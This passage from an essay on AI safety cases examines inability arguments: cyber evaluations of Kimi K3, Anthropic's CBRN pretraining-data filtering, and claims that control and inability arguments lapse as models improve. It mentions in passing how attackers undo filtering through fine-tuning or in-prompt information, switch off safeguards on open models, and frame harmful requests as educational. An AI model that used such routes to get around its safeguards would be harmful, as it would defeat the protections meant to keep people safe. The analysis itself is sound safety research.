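Such a comparison can also become outdated quickly. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3. One of the tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit from a known vulnerability. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. These scores are not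 comparable with those from Moonshot's in-house test, which is different, but on that test the score rose from 33.3% to 81.0% between consecutive releases about three months apart. An argument in July that Moonshot's open models were far from dangerous would have needed a very short T.

### Anthropic's filtering report

Anthropic tried to keep models from learning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by filtering their pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. They replaced the filtered documents with others from a larger pool to keep the two training sets the same size.

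At the chosen filter setting, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. This is good evidence that the filter removed some dangerous knowledge with little loss of other abilities. However, the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model with expert knowledge.

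The work also shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model. The researchers tested their classifiers on artificial documents, and a large model prompted to recognise harmful content did best. But when they added a prompted classifier as a second stage after a smaller, fine-tuned one, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A safety case based on the classifier's test results would not have revealed this failure.

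Chen, Tucker and colleagues do not test relearning in their report. They leave to future work the question of how much of the reduction an attacker could reverse by fine-tuning the model or putting information in the prompt. Their result therefore provides a starting score for a limited inability claim, but does not show how hard the removed knowledge would be to relearn. For a model that Anthropic hosts without offering fine-tuning, testing with information in the prompt is more important.

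Both companies report how much a score fell, which is useful and still uncommon. To support an inability claim, they would also need to report the score after retraining with a stated budget and dataset, the score when the model has access to documents and search, and what the cheapest alternative model could do. Moonshot has partly covered the last of these by testing a rival's model.

### A layer, a separate goal, or an expiring argument

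Siddiqui and colleagues value removal as one safeguard among several. They want developers to control capabilities through the training data, changes to the weights, and restrictions on the finished system, because each fails in a different way. This makes sense for a hosted model, where an attacker who gets past a filter in the training data still faces the provider's monitoring. The safeguards are much less independent for an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning and supplied text together defeated every combination of defences they tried, and a user can switch off any restrictions in the surrounding software.

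Layers can also interfere with one another. Siddiqui and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model trained without any examples of unwanted behaviour may represent that behaviour poorly, which can make it harder to control. A developer should therefore test the combination it plans to release instead of adding up results from separate experiments.

Safety engineering offers another reason to filter, even when filtering cannot support an inability claim. Feakins and colleagues describe the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an organisation keeps reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A developer that refused to filter would have trouble calling that disproportionate, unless the filter noticeably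 damaged useful abilities or other models already made the knowledge just as easy to get.

Siddiqui and colleagues also argue that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Aligned behaviour depends on context, since the same answer may be appropriate in a classroom and dangerous elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would set hard limits that apply in every context. The distinction is useful because someone who trains away an open model's refusals can immediately use the knowledge it has, but must still teach it any knowledge it lacks.

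Siddiqui and colleagues define the goal as ensuring that nobody can elicit a capability, even with hostile methods, but they accept that current techniques fall short. If a system can learn, a limit that rests only on missing knowledge lasts only until the knowledge is relearned, so its strength depends on the time and resources that takes. A hosted system can have firmer limits, but these come from its provider's restrictions on what users and the system can do.

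A third group of researchers expects inability arguments to stop working as systems improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts this for both inability and control arguments, because both require a system's capabilities to stay below some threshold. Developers of sufficiently advanced systems would then have to show that the systems can be trusted. Clymer and colleagues also expect a system that can automate half of all cognitive work to have some dangerous capabilities.

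There is evidence that this has begun. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, points to Anthropic's decision to move Claude Opus 4 to ASL-3, a higher level on the company's scale of safeguards, because of its increased weapons-related capabilities. OpenAI added monitors to GPT-5 that can withhold potentially harmful biological and chemical information. Both companies were adding restraints to hosted models, and by Schulz's account both had until then relied mostly on their models' inability.

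These decisions are strong evidence that general progress can end an inability argument. They are weaker evidence about knowledge removal, because neither tested whether a developer could have preserved the argument by removing a narrow body of knowledge. Clymer and colleagues think missing facts might hold back even very capable systems. A system may program very well and still not know how a particular server is set up. But an agent that can connect to the server may be able to find out, and a more capable agent will probably need fewer attempts.
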